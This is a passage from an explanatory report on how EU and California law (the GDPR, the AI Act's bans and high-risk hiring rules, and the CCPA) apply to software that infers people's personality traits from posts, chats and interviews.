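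Posts that anyone can read are still personal data. A firm that scores them for personality needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It must normally tell those people about the scoring, even if it has never dealt with them directly, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company must also tell users if it builds personality profiles from their chats. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

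The predicted score is personal data too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script count as the candidate's personal data, because they are an assessment of that person. People can therefore ask for their scores and dispute wrong ones. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate but sets no minimum accuracy for predictions. A company that records "high in neuroticism" as a fact, based on a model that is right 60% of the time, is in a weaker legal position than one that records an estimate with its margin of error.

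Stricter rules cover data about matters such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Personality is not one of these matters, but in 2022 the court held that the rules also cover data that reveal one of them indirectly. If a company treats a high neuroticism score as a sign of depression, it is probably processing health data.

For job applicants, the most important provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a German credit agency, ruling that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the rule could apply to an interview-scoring vendor if employers routinely follow its rankings.

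In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act does not change the GDPR.

### The bans in the EU AI Act

The bans discussed here have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the main guide to what the bans mean, but it is not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

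The EU AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. "Personality traits and characteristics" covers much more than the Big Five, since the Act's examples include nationality, number of children and type of car. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

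The ban mostly concerns the police, but it can also apply to private firms that work for the police or have a legal duty to assess such risks, as banks do with money laundering. According to the European Commission, it does not cover ordinary business use when any link to crime is incidental. The ban probably would not apply to an employer that avoids applicants with low predicted honesty-humility. It is less clear whether it would apply to a product whose stated purpose is to predict which applicants will steal, because the link to crime would no longer be incidental.

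The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. It covers systems that rate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics. It applies only if the rating leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

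The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring could cover a landlord who turned away tenants because software judged them disagreeable from old Reddit comments. Interview answers come from the hiring process itself, so the ban would apply to an employer who scored them only if applicants were treated unjustifiably or disproportionately. Targeted advertising is generally allowed if it uses relevant data, follows consumer and privacy law and does not treat people unfairly. Lenders face a stricter rule, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids them to use information from social networks when assessing a person's ability to repay a loan.

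The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this to job applicants. However, the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text.

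An employer could therefore run applicants' written answers through SenticNet and rank the applicants by fear or anger without breaking this rule. If the software also measured how applicants typed, the ban could apply, because the guidelines treat keystroke patterns as biometric data. Judging sadness from tone of voice in a video interview is banned, but scoring a transcript of the interview appears not to be. The definition covers emotions and intentions but not lasting traits, so it is unclear whether a neuroticism score computed from a voice counts. But a system that detects anxiety as a step in computing the score probably does infer an emotion.

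The Act requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but its definition of emotion recognition excludes chatbots that infer sadness from typed messages. The GDPR's duty to inform still applies. The Act also bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. High neuroticism is not in itself a listed vulnerability, so a case against targeting people for it would probably have to rest on manipulation.

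### Hiring as a high-risk use

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment tools among the high-risk uses, which the law permits under conditions. Some minor tools in the listed areas can be exempt from the high-risk category, but systems that profile people cannot, so software that predicts job applicants' personalities is high-risk.

The system's maker will have to manage risks, check the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A vendor would still have to publish a figure that buyers could compare with others, which few do now.

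These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union moved the date for hiring and similar uses to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards for proving compliance were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

Products already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches before then and leaves its system unchanged, as IBM did with Watson for several years, could keep selling it without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

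### California's rules on inferences

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, inferences are personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", predispositions, attitudes or abilities. A Big Five score fits this description closely. Californians can ask a company what it has inferred about them, and can ask it to correct, delete or stop selling their personal information. The Act covers companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Since 2023, job applicants have had the same rights as consumers.

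California's privacy law excludes information that people have made public themselves, but this may not exempt a firm that scores public posts. The state's Attorney General concluded in a 2022 opinion that an inference a company uses to build a profile is personal information even if the facts behind it were public, and that the company must disclose it on request, although it may keep its algorithm secret. Courts don't have to follow the opinion. A firm that sells scores of people it has no dealings with will usually also be a data broker under state law, and since August 2026 brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website.

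California also regulates how employers use such scores in making decisions. Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 treat computer tests of an applicant's personality as automated decision systems, so an employer can be liable for any discrimination that results. From 1 January 2027, if a company covered by the privacy law lets software replace human judgement in hiring, it must tell applicants beforehand and explain the result on request. It must also let them opt out, unless an exception applies, such as a right of appeal to someone with the authority to change the decision. These duties don't apply if a member of staff understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to overrule the score.
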